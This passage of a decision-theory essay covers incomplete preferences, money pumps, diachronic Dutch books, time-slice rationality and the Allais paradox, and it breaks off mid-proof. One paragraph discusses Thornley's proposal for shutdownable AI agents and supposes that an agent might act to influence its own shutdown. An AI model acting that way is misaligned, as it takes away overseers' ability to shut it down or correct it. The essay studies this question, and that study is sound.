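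Some critics on the forums where Thornley published the argument thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since people also use the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss must have a certain kind of consistency. One critic proved a small theorem of this kind. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between possible worlds, and can't be made to pay on balance for a series of moves that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, it must demand payment to go from $w_3$ to $w_1$. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only excludes circular preferences. The critic had already noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, because the agent has a price for every move.

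The two eventually agreed on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Another critic asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still can't be described as maximising expected utility. Thornley answered that the agent can be as powerful as we like, provided it has a gap like the one between $A$ and $B$ and a way to avoid the two pumps.

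### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that agents avoid them by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. In single-souring, the woman turned down $A$ when she accepted $B$. Because $A^-$ is worse than $A$, she refuses it and keeps $B$.

The rule never makes her choose something she likes less than an available alternative, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down $X$ and now has to choose between $Y$ and $Z$. She wouldn't have turned down $X$ if both were worse than it. If $Y$ is worse than $X$, the rule excludes $Y$ and she is left with $Z$. $Z$ can't be worse than $Y$, because by transitivity it would then be worse than $X$ too, and she would not have turned down $X$.

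This is the milder form of resoluteness, which means keeping to a plan unless one prefers not to. It couldn't save the coffee drinker, but it is enough here because the past only has to settle choices that the woman's preferences leave open.

Gustafsson argues against using the past even in this way. By separability, taking $A^-$ at the last step can't be irrational, because $A$ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer $B$. But the two choices together are irrational. He assumes that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must have been to accept $B$. He concludes that she should keep $A$ whenever the alternative leads to a choice between $A^-$ and $B$, and uses this requirement to build a pump that compels a loss. An agent following Thornley's rule avoids that loss too, because the rule violates separability. Thornley's reply is strongest against predictions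 about what capable agents will do, because an agent that can remember what it turned down, and loses nothing it cares about by doing so, has no obvious reason to ignore it.

Taken literally, however, the rule doesn't help in single-sweetening. If the woman refuses $B$, she has turned down only $B$, and $A$ is no worse than $B$. Thornley therefore also proposes a broader rule that he calls Caprice. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rules out any sequence if another would do at least as well by all her standards and better by at least one. She then chooses arbitrarily among those that remain. This rules out keeping $A$, because accepting both trades would get her $A^+$.

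| Rule | Possible results in single-souring | Possible results in single-sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Never choose what you like less | $A$, $B$ or $A^-$ | $A$, $B$ or $A^+$ |
| Trade only for something you prefer | $A$ | $A$ |
| Never choose what is worse than something turned down | $A$ or $B$ | $A$, $B$ or $A^+$ |
| Caprice | $A$ or $B$ | $B$ or $A^+$ |

### A committee that must agree

The rule of trading only for something better comes from *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), which interprets a missing preference as a disposition to keep whatever one has. Wentworth compares such an agent to a committee that acts only when every member consents. We can treat the woman as a committee of two, where one member gives enjoyment a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. The first vetoes a move from $A$ to $B$ and the second vetoes a move back, but both approve of a raise.

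Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, and one option is preferred to another exactly when every member assigns it higher utility. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed. Wentworth left gambles as an open problem, but Nau proves a related result for them in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If we remove completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities, rather than just one, represents the preferences.

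The committee model can also describe an agent whose preferences depend on how it got where it is. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move from one to the other, so he never has to rank them. Splitting states also helps describe a financial market, whose behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders as well as on prices. But the same method made Ngo's traveller consistent, and if it is always allowed, some committee fits every agent. One reader worried about this, and about inferring from incomplete preferences that a mind really contains several parties. Wentworth agreed that behaving like a committee differs from being built as one, though he suspected that the first would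 be hard to evolve without the second.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether a committee could remain one rather than come to act as a single agent. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell credit the objection to a colleague, Nate Soares, and illustrate it with two friends, John and David, who must share a pizza. Each friend can veto any change of topping, and they decide on each offer without considering later ones.

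| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in advance in which each gives up his veto. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Without the contract, they keep what they have, and expected utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. With it, they accept either offer, and expected utility rises to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

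If pepperoni is three times as likely to be offered as anchovy, this contract lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by randomising, so that John always gives up his veto but David gives up his only with probability 1/3. They then gain anchovy as often as they lose it, and the overall effect is to replace a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. This raises David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

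Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Such an agent can fill in its missing preferences, at random if necessary, so that some probability moves from worse options to better ones and none moves the other way. If no three options are related like this, we can group options between which the agent has no preference. The groups form a single ranking, so the agent already has a utility function. They conclude that an agent with gaps has an incentive to close them, and that only a utility maximiser has no further contract to sign.

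They describe the argument as informal and list several problems with it. The friends might disagree about which offers are likely. The friends are also strangely inconsistent, since they plan far ahead when they write the contract but not at all when they trade. This combination makes sense if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, sets the preferences beforehand.

Thornley's objection focuses on this inconsistency. The friends need a contract only because they use a short-sighted veto. An agent that follows Caprice accepts anchovy whenever it can see that pepperoni will follow, and it does so without filling the gaps in its preferences. If it can't see this, it misses the pepperoni but never learns that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won. A far-sighted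 designer might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this is a much weaker conclusion than the claim that capable agents will complete their own.

### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley's answer is to add chance nodes to the tree. Suppose the recruiter offers $A^+$ only half the time, and the woman would then accept it with probability 0.2. Moving to the orchestra gives her a 0.1 chance of $A^+$ and a 0.9 chance of $B$. If enjoyment has weight 0.4, this gamble is worth 4.26 and $A$ is worth 6; if it has weight 0.6, the gamble is worth 5.84 and $A$ is worth 4. Because the ranking depends on the weight, she has a preference gap between the gamble and $A$ and may refuse to move.

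One critic objected that she could instead plan to accept $A^+$ whenever she gets the chance. She would then end up with $A^+$ or $B$, neither of which is worse than $A$ and one of which is better, so keeping $A$ looks like a mistake. This objection relies on the principle that she must prefer any gamble that does better on one side of a coin flip and no worse on the other. But that principle makes her preferences circular. Write $[X,Y]$ for a gamble that gives $X$ on heads and $Y$ on tails. Under the principle, she must prefer $B$ to $[B^-,A^+]$, $[B^-,A^+]$ to $A$, $A$ to $[A^-,B^+]$, and $[A^-,B^+]$ to $B$. So Thornley seems right to reject it.

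It would also be a mistake to judge gambles only by comparing their results for each side of the coin. Suppose a toss decides which of two envelopes contains $A$ and which contains $B$, and someone then adds a dollar to the left one. The choice is between $[A^+,B^+]$ and $[B,A]$. Whichever way the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the contents. But the left envelope gives her an even chance of $A^+$ or $B^+$, and the right one an even chance of $A$ or $B$. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left. Both members of her committee would agree, since the left envelope has the higher expected value at either weight.

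### Petersen's invulnerability result

Thornley's rule has a short proof for simple trees. Petersen (2023) gives a more general treatment in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences allow it to.

The preferences only have to avoid cycles in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one, so they don't have to be transitive. Avoiding these cycles guarantees that nobody can force a loss on an agent that knows the tree, even if it never looks ahead. To deal with losses that are permitted but not forced, Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent considers the acceptable plans among those still available and drops any that was worse than another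 plan at an earlier node. In single-souring, this excludes $A^-$ after the move to $B$, because at the start it was worse than keeping $A$.

Petersen proves that an agent with this rule is invulnerable in any finite tree without chance nodes, whether it is naive or sophisticated. With chance nodes, the result holds for naive choosers only if an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Sophisticated choosers don't need that condition, but they still need the rule, because ordinary backward induction isn't enough to protect an agent whose preferences have gaps. The result contradicts the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility, because the argument for that claim covers only one way of choosing.

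He also asks whether the rule would gradually fill the gaps, as past refusals leave the agent with less and less freedom. He argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows its tree, because all the plans it could acceptably have followed were open to it from the start. It can happen if the tree continues in ways the agent didn't foresee and new options appear. Even then, if the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two in the same class but none from different classes, it remains free to choose between the best options of each class however many choices it faces. The woman will always take the best accountancy job over a worse one, but her past choices will never make her rank it against the best orchestra job. The proofs for unforeseen continuations leave out chance nodes, though Petersen doubts that including them would change much.

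### Acting as one agent without a single ranking

In the discussion of the paper, Wentworth objected that this only makes the agent fill its preference gaps at the beginning. The agent picks one acceptable plan, and from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that attributing these preferences to the agent leads to bad predictions. If the agent takes $B$ when it could have had $A$ or $A^+$, we might infer that it prefers $B$ to $A^+$, but next time it may take $A^+$. If we infer instead that it is indifferent between $B$ and $A^+$, we will expect it to choose $B^+$ for certain from $A^+$, $B$ and $B^+$, but it may well choose $A^+$.

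The dispute matters in practice for proposals such as Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which would train AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they have no preference about being shut down sooner or later. For this purpose, Wentworth cares about what the agent does, not which plans it would have found acceptable. Another participant pointed out that in single-sweetening, a far-sighted agent with $A$ must accept $B$ to have a chance of $A^+$. It therefore accepts an option it doesn't prefer to $A$ in order to get an improved version of $A$, and an agent might try to influence its own shutdown for similar reasons. Petersen agreed that his rule alone wouldn't prevent this, and relied on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

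An agent like this chooses based on its past options as well as its present ones. Suppose two women with the same preferences both have $B$ and can exchange it for $A^-$. The first gave up $A$ to join the orchestra, while the second never had an offer from the firm. Thornley's rule forbids only the first woman to make the exchange. Some critics infer that she has acquired a preference for $B$ over $A^-$. Thornley answers that a preference should involve more than reliable choice, such as a willingness to shift probability from $A^-$ to $B$ when possible.

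Petersen proves that the agent's agent-moments agree about what is acceptable, in that something is acceptable to her at the start if and only if it is acceptable to her later. She would therefore never pay a friend to stop her later self from choosing, as the woman waiting for her 15 dollars did.

But this agreement is easy to achieve when the agent has few preferences. As long as changing jobs costs nothing, she can go back and forth between the firm and the orchestra for years without breaking Thornley's rule. If each change costs her a little, she can leave the firm but can't return without breaking the rule, because she would end up with something worse than the $A$ she turned down. An agent with gaps between all its options could do anything without suffering a loss, just like the agent that is indifferent to everything.

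Safety from loss therefore doesn't make her one agent. If we had decided beforehand to look for someone who wants the best-paid or most enjoyable job, her choices wouldn't fit. They would fit someone who wants a job that no other available job beats by all her standards. This goal is definite, since it excludes $A^-$ whenever she could have had $A$. She needs her memory to pursue it, because an agent-moment that has forgotten $A$ has no reason to refuse $A^-$.

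## Whether an agent's earlier and later stages must agree

The woman with two job offers may end up with $A^-$ if she forgets that she turned down $A$. If one person had turned down $A$ and someone else had later accepted $A^-$, neither would have made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the same person made both choices. Much of the debate is about beliefs, because there is a standard rule for how a later agent-moment's beliefs should follow from an earlier one's.

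### A bookmaker who knows how someone will change his mind

The rule is conditionalisation. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If $P_0$ gives an agent's credences before she learns that $E$ is true, and $P_1$ gives them afterwards, the rule requires that for every claim $H$,

$$P_1(H)=P_0(H\mid E)=\frac{P_0(H\wedge E)}{P_0(E)}.$$

Her new confidence in $H$ should be the confidence she already had in $H$ on the supposition that $E$.

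Suppose a football supporter thinks on Friday that rain on Saturday is as likely as not, and that his team has a 0.75 chance of winning if it rains. When he sees rain on Saturday morning, he should be 0.75 confident of a win. But rain makes him gloomy, and he will be only 0.65 confident. A bookmaker who knows this can offer him three bets. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives suitable stakes, in dollars:

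| | Rain, team wins | Rain, team doesn't win | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, on Friday | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Bet 2, on Friday | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Bet 3, on Saturday if it rains | −35 | +65 | No bet |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Every bet is fair by the supporter's credences at the time. On Friday, Bet 1 has an expected value of $0.5\times(0.75\times25-0.25\times75)=0$, and Bet 2 offers even odds on an outcome he considers 50% likely. On Saturday, Bet 3 has an expected value of $-0.65\times35+0.35\times65=0$. If the bookmaker adds a cent to each day's offer, the supporter has reason to accept every bet, and he loses almost 5 dollars whatever happens.

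A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend the laws of probability for credences. David Lewis extended the argument to bets that a bookmaker offers at different times. He proved that an agent who follows any rule other than conditionalisation is open to a sure loss in some natural cases of learning, and Paul Teller publicised the proof in 1973.

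Bets 1 and 3 are opposite sides of a 100-dollar bet on the team. The supporter backs his team at Friday's odds and bets against it at Saturday's, so if it rains these two bets cost him 10 dollars whether his team wins or not. Adding Bet 2 makes him lose the same amount whether or not it rains. In general, if the stake is $S$, his credence in $E$ is $e$, and learning $E$ will leave his credence in $H$ $d$ lower than the rule requires, the bookmaker can make $S\times d\times e$ for certain. If his credence will be too high, the bookmaker takes the other side of Bets 1 and 3.

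Foresight doesn't always help. The woman who expected to prefer 10 dollars on day 10 could protect herself by turning down the dealer's first exchange. But if the bookmaker will offer Bet 3 on Saturday whenever it rains, the supporter gains nothing by refusing the Friday bets. By his Friday credences, Bet 3 costs him 10 dollars on average if it rains, so he would pay up to 5 dollars to stop himself from taking it. The bookmaker makes the same 5 dollars, apart from the added cents.

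### Deferring to one's later beliefs

Conditionalisation compares an agent's credences with her past ones. The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, compares them with the credences she expects to have. It requires that

$$P_0\big(H\mid P_1(H)=n\big)=n,$$

so that on the supposition that she will later have credence $n$ in $H$, she has credence $n$ in it now. If a patient knows that she will be optimistic about her health once she has read her test results, it seems that she should be optimistic already.

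Van Fraassen also relied on a Dutch book. We can reuse the supporter's three bets by replacing rain with the claim that on Saturday his credence in a win will be 0.65. If he thinks this claim is as likely as not, and his credence in a win given that it is true is 0.75, he loses 5 dollars as before.

But the principle has clear counterexamples. A woman eating cereal is certain that it is cereal. She expects to be quite unsure in ten years what she had for breakfast today, but she shouldn't doubt it now. Drugs that distort belief, such as alcohol, also create counterexamples. A man may know that after several drinks tonight he will be confident that he can drive home safely, but this is no reason to be confident of it now. A common amendment makes an exception when the agent expects to have lost evidence or to be irrational.

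A bookmaker can profit from these people too. Suppose the woman is 0.99 confident today that she is eating cereal and will be 0.3 confident of it in ten years. He sells her a ticket for 98 dollars that pays 100 if she is eating cereal today, then buys it back ten years later for 31. She is certain to lose 67 dollars, but forgetting a breakfast is hardly irrational. David Christensen argued in 1991 that because the Dutch book argument for reflection supports a principle with such obvious counterexamples, we should also doubt the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation.

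*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* tries to separate good Dutch books from bad ones. It counts an agent as incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the laws of probability pass this test, but the one for reflection fails. The supporter is certain to lose only because the claim "my credence will be 0.65" is true exactly when he accepts Bet 3. If we reinterpret the claim as one about snow, he might accept all three bets on a day without snow and gain 60 dollars. The paper leaves open whether there is a good Dutch book for conditionalisation.

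### A couple who share their money

Christensen's best-known objection concerns a couple with different beliefs. Suppose a woman is 0.7 confident that it will rain tomorrow and her husband is 0.5 confident. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 69 dollars that pays 100 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from her husband for 51. Each expects to gain a dollar. But together they lose 18 dollars whatever the weather, because the 100 dollars she receives if it rains is matched by the 100 he owes, and neither ticket pays if it stays dry.

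Two people can accept bets that together guarantee a loss (a Dutch book) without either of them being irrational. The bets show that their credences differ, perhaps because one saw a forecast that the other missed. Christensen showed that a Dutch book against one person over time is equivalent to a Dutch book against two people at one time. So a sure loss over time shows that an agent's earlier and later stages disagree, and we need some other reason to call that disagreement a fault.

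A couple who share their money should talk before they bet, and for the same reason a person should keep notes for her later self. But talking doesn't always produce agreement. On Saturday the supporter remembers that he was more confident on Friday, and thinks he was being too optimistic.

The supporter seems to go wrong by letting his gloom affect his estimate, although it isn't evidence about football. If Friday's estimate was sound, the whole fault lies in Saturday's. He would be just as wrong if he had never thought about the match before.

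### Time-slice rationality

Hedden generalises this explanation. According to his theory, time-slice rationality, what someone ought to believe at one time never depends directly on what she believes at other times. He adds that her opinions about her own past and future beliefs should influence her only as her opinions about other people's beliefs do. She should defer to her later self, as she would to a weather forecaster, when she expects that self to have more evidence and to assess it rationally.

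Hedden imagines a physicist who favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal, although he learns nothing new during the day. This seems irrational, but a conference whose members favour those same interpretations may not contain anyone irrational. Hedden explains the difference by evidence, not by a special requirement that a person agree with himself. The fickle physicist has the same evidence all day, while the physicists at the conference have different evidence. If they shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

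In one of Hedden's two main arguments against conditionalisation, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Conditionalisation requires a person to update from her own earlier credences, so the copy in Los Angeles would have to settle whether she is the original woman before she knew what the rule required of her. Hedden thinks she only has to consider her evidence to work out what to believe.

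The other argument uses an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on the toss of a coin. If he goes by sea, he will lose his memory of the journey on arrival and seem to remember the mountains instead. If he goes by the mountains, he is certain of this on the way, but once he arrives he should be only 0.5 confident, because he would have the same apparent memory in either case. Yet he has learned nothing new about his route, so by conditionalisation he should remain certain. Hedden objects that conditionalisation makes rationality depend on a past the traveller can no longer access.

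His replacement assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. This gives a single rational starting point $P$, and someone whose total evidence is $E$ should have credence $P(H\mid E)$ in $H$. If her evidence grows from $E_1$ to $E_1\wedge E_2$, her credence goes from $P(H\mid E_1)$ to $P(H\mid E_1\wedge E_2)$, as conditionalisation requires. Her agent-moments agree because each responds correctly to its evidence. If she forgets something, they may stop agreeing without any of them being at fault.

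This assumption is very strong. Jurors who have heard the same trial often disagree, and we don't usually call any of them irrational. Hedden replies that jurors also have different background knowledge, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable.

Hedden doesn't extend the assumption to preferences, and this matters more for an agent with goals. No evidence settles whether to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. He accepts that a person's preferences at any one moment should be transitive, but nothing in his theory requires them to be stable over time. A woman who wanted something different every hour could be perfectly rational, although we would struggle to find any goal that her choices jointly served.

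### Bad results without irrational choices

Hedden objects that the bookmaker argument assumes its conclusion. He compares the supporter on Friday and the supporter on Saturday to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal. Similarly, each agent-moment expects to do better by accepting its bets, but both would prefer that neither had bet. If two suspects can bring about a bad result without being irrational, we need an argument that two agent-moments can't.

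One difference is that people usually care about their later selves, while the suspects care only about themselves. Hedden replies that the supporter's preferences should already include any such concern. The concern wouldn't help anyway, since on both days he wants the same person to have more money, and only his view of how to get it changes.

Hedden holds that only decisions at particular instants can be rational or irrational, because carrying out a series of actions depends on what the agent's later stages do. A series can therefore go badly even if no choice in it is irrational, as Arntzenius and colleagues hold of Eve's choices in the Satan's Apple case. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to deny that rationality requires people to follow their earlier plans.

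Reasoning takes time, however. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that the norms of rationality that hold over time are norms for processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't affect such norms. If someone starts adding up a bill and absent-mindedly begins subtracting halfway down, the mistake is hard to locate in any single instant. Hedden answered that there may well be requirements on reasoning, but that they derive from the requirements that hold at each moment. On this view, a pattern of reasoning is good because it tends to produce good attitudes.

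If rationality places no requirements on agents over time, we also need to explain why some people's choices over time look so foolish. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019) compares two game shows. In one, a contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. He slightly prefers the beach, so he puts a 50-dollar voucher in box B. A moment later he comes to prefer skiing and takes box A, losing the voucher. In the other, a die roll determines which of two holidays is in which box. The contestant puts the voucher in the box with a five-in-six chance of containing his favourite, but his favourite turns out to be in the other box, so he takes that one and loses the voucher.

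Both contestants miss out on 50 dollars, and both may have placed the voucher sensibly. The first did so if he thought he was at least as likely to keep his preference as to change it. Yet only he seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that he could have hidden his change of heart by taking the box with the voucher, whereas the second contestant could not have hidden his bad luck. People want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves, partly because others prefer to work with someone steady. Someone who exposes his fickleness for no good reason therefore acts against a desire he has at that moment.

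This explains well why we judge the two contestants differently. It also gives most people a reason to stick to their plans, but that reason depends on having an audience or having internalised one. An agent that cared only about money would have no such reason, and Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about agents like that.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a more basic role. He notes that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they settle some questions in advance by forming intentions. An agent who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it, has to make it fit with her beliefs and other intentions, and looks for ways to carry it out. A woman who intends to spend August in Norway stops comparing Norway with Spain, turns down work in August, and looks up ferries.

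Her plan is only partial at first. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues against Hedden that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm that holds over time, a requirement to fill in the details of such plans. This requirement might not reduce to norms for single moments. On any given day in spring she can reasonably put off arranging the ferry until tomorrow, but if she does so every day she will never get to Norway.

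Resistance to reconsideration needs a limit, though. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman, 2010) discusses Bratman's test, which requires someone forming an intention to expect that she won't regret following through and will regret failing to. The man who sets his alarm to go running passes this test. At six he will want to stay in bed, but later he will be glad if he ran and sorry if he didn't. His change of preference is temporary, so he can rationally resist it.

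Bratman's test rules out the intention in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. She gets the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and she won't regret refusing. According to Bratman, she therefore can't rationally form the intention at midnight. His theory differs here from full resolute choice, since a resolute chooser would plan to drink, collect the million and then drink.

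Hinchman argues that the test isn't strict enough. Suppose the agent also has an important lecture to prepare that morning, and thinking again about the toxin would be worse for her than a day of illness. She would now regret reopening the question and wouldn't regret following through, so she passes Bratman's test. But she still has no reason to drink the toxin. The case is no different from one in which a second billionaire pays her for still having the intention at noon. Hinchman, who had earlier taken the opposite view of this case, concludes that the agent can't form the intention here either.

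He proposes instead that following through on an intention means trusting the self that formed it. To form an intention, someone has to presume that her present self will deserve that trust when the time comes. The runner can presume this because he chose to run for what running would do for him, but the woman with the toxin can't, because she would be choosing only in order to have the intention. So on Hinchman's account, a later agent-moment should defer to an earlier one only if the earlier one had the right kind of reason.

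### Making oneself one agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject as whoever will occupy her body later. She argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent. Even at a single moment, a person's desires may conflict, but she has only one body to act with, so she has to decide as one agent. The same is true over time, since almost anything worth doing takes a while, and starting it makes sense only if she will go on with it.

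Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, makes a stronger claim, that to act, someone has to choose on a principle she expects to keep guiding her later. Hinchman reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, when someone acts, she must regard herself, rather than some impulse inside her, as the cause of what she does. Second, if she chooses for this one occasion only, she identifies completely with her present impulse and can no longer tell herself apart from it. Korsgaard says that such a person would be "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

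If this argument works, disagreement between agent-moments would threaten the agent's ability to act, whether or not any of her choices was irrational. This is a different kind of fault from the one Hedden denies.

Hinchman objects that Korsgaard assumes without argument that only a shared principle can unify an agent over time. On his account, trust between earlier and later selves could unify an agent without any principle. Bratman made a similar point about one of her earlier books, asking why someone couldn't make a decision and trust himself to reconsider it only when that was reasonable. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* also finds her notion of an agent's unity problematic.

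Another difficulty is that a shared principle doesn't guarantee agreement. The woman who divides each reward by one plus the delay in days applies the same completely general principle every day, and she can expect to go on following it. Yet on day 10 it leads her to abandon the plan it favoured on day 0. Korsgaard could require a principle that keeps favouring the same plan as time passes, but then that requirement produces the agreement, and the argument about impulses doesn't show that every agent must meet it.

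### The young nobleman

In the cases so far, the later agent-moment has usually been forgetful, gloomy or impatient. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a lasting change of values instead. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

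Parfit thinks the wife may regard herself as bound to refuse. On his theory, being the same person over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories and lasting intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already argued that a commitment may bind someone less as these connections weaken. On this view, the middle-aged man can't release his wife from her promise because she made it to the young man, and the two are so weakly connected that they count as different people.

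Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, answers that this argument defeats itself. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away land that this other self would inherit. Parfit says that nobody can bind someone else by a promise, but the young man is trying to do exactly that. His wife has also aged by about twenty years and may no longer be the self who promised. If enough connections remain for the promise to bind her, enough may also remain for her husband to release her. Beck seems right that we can't count the nobleman as two people when deciding whom his wife promised and as one person when deciding whether he may give away the estate.

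Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, uses a version without the wife. The nobleman will inherit 100,000 dollars at 60. In his youth he can sign away 50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give 50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does both, the donations cancel out. Hedden doesn't have to decide whether the young man and the older man are the same person. In the original case, the young man best serves his ideals by signing, and the older man best serves his own by asking for the land back.

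| What he does | Young man's ranking | Older man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 1st | 4th |
| Gives nothing | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives to the right only | 4th | 1st |

Each man prefers to give, whatever the other does. Together they waste the money, although both would rather have kept it. Hedden thinks neither makes a mistake if the young man can't control what he will do at 60. But if the young man knows that he would carry out any decision he makes now, he should decide to give to the left and not to the right, and it would be irrational to leave open whether he will give to the right.

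By Bratman's test, the young man can't simply intend to remain generous to the peasants. He expects that at 60 he will regret giving the land away and won't regret keeping it. Unlike the runner, the older man can't look forward to being glad that he resisted his change of heart, because the change is permanent. This explains why the nobleman needs a legal document, which binds him by changing his later options. But the test favours the older man's view only because it comes later. If his socialism returned at 70, he would be glad that he had given the land away, and the young man's intention might pass the test.

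On Korsgaard's theory, the young man's attitude to himself looks like the problem. He doesn't expect his later self to carry on what he has started, and he asks his wife to thwart that later self. If acting requires choosing on a principle that will go on guiding him, it is unclear how he can act on his socialism. Yet he plainly does act, and very effectively, when he signs the document, secures the promise, and correctly predicts what he will want. So it seems that this kind of disunity doesn't stop someone from being an agent, though it limits which of their choices we can attribute to a single pursuit.

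Hedden therefore seems right that neither the young man nor the older one has to be irrational. But their two donations together don't serve either man's politics, and to predict both, an observer would have to attribute a different goal to each man. In Parfit's version the peasants get their land, so the outcome fits a single goal, but only because the young man has taken the decision away from his older self, who would have kept the estate.

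## Branches that did not happen: should they affect a choice?

The nobleman's two selves disagree because his values change. An agent whose values never change can still abandon her plans if her preference between two options depends on what she would have got had chance gone differently. The independence axiom forbids such preferences, but many people have them. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953.

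### The Allais choices

In the first problem, someone chooses between two options:

- $A$: one million euros for certain.
- $B$: an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

In a separate problem, she chooses between two others:

- $C$: an 11 per cent chance of one million, and otherwise nothing.
- $D$: a 10 per cent chance of five million, and otherwise nothing.

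Most people choose $A$ and $D$. To see why this violates independence, imagine that she draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $C$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Within each problem, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. The problems differ only in whether that shared prize is a million or nothing, and under independence a shared prize can't affect her preference. No utility function fits her choices either. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing $A$ implies that $0.11\,u(1)$ is greater than $0.10\,u(5)$, and choosing $D$ implies that it is smaller.

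### Hammond's theorem

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) derives independence from assumptions about how an agent behaves in decision trees. The central argument needs only one chance node and one choice node. With probability $\alpha$, the agent reaches the choice node, where she can choose lottery $L$ or lottery $M$. Otherwise she gets lottery $N$. At the start, her two plans amount to the lotteries $\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N$ and $\alpha M+(1-\alpha)N$.

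Suppose she prefers $L$ to $M$ when they are her only options.

1. At the choice node, $N$ is no longer possible. By separability, she chooses as if $L$ and $M$ had been her only options all along, so she takes $L$.
2. By dynamic consistency, she does at the node whatever she planned to do, so she must have planned to take $L$.
3. If she had liked the other plan at least as much, she could have adopted it and would then have taken $M$. So at the start she prefers $\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N$ to $\alpha M+(1-\alpha)N$.

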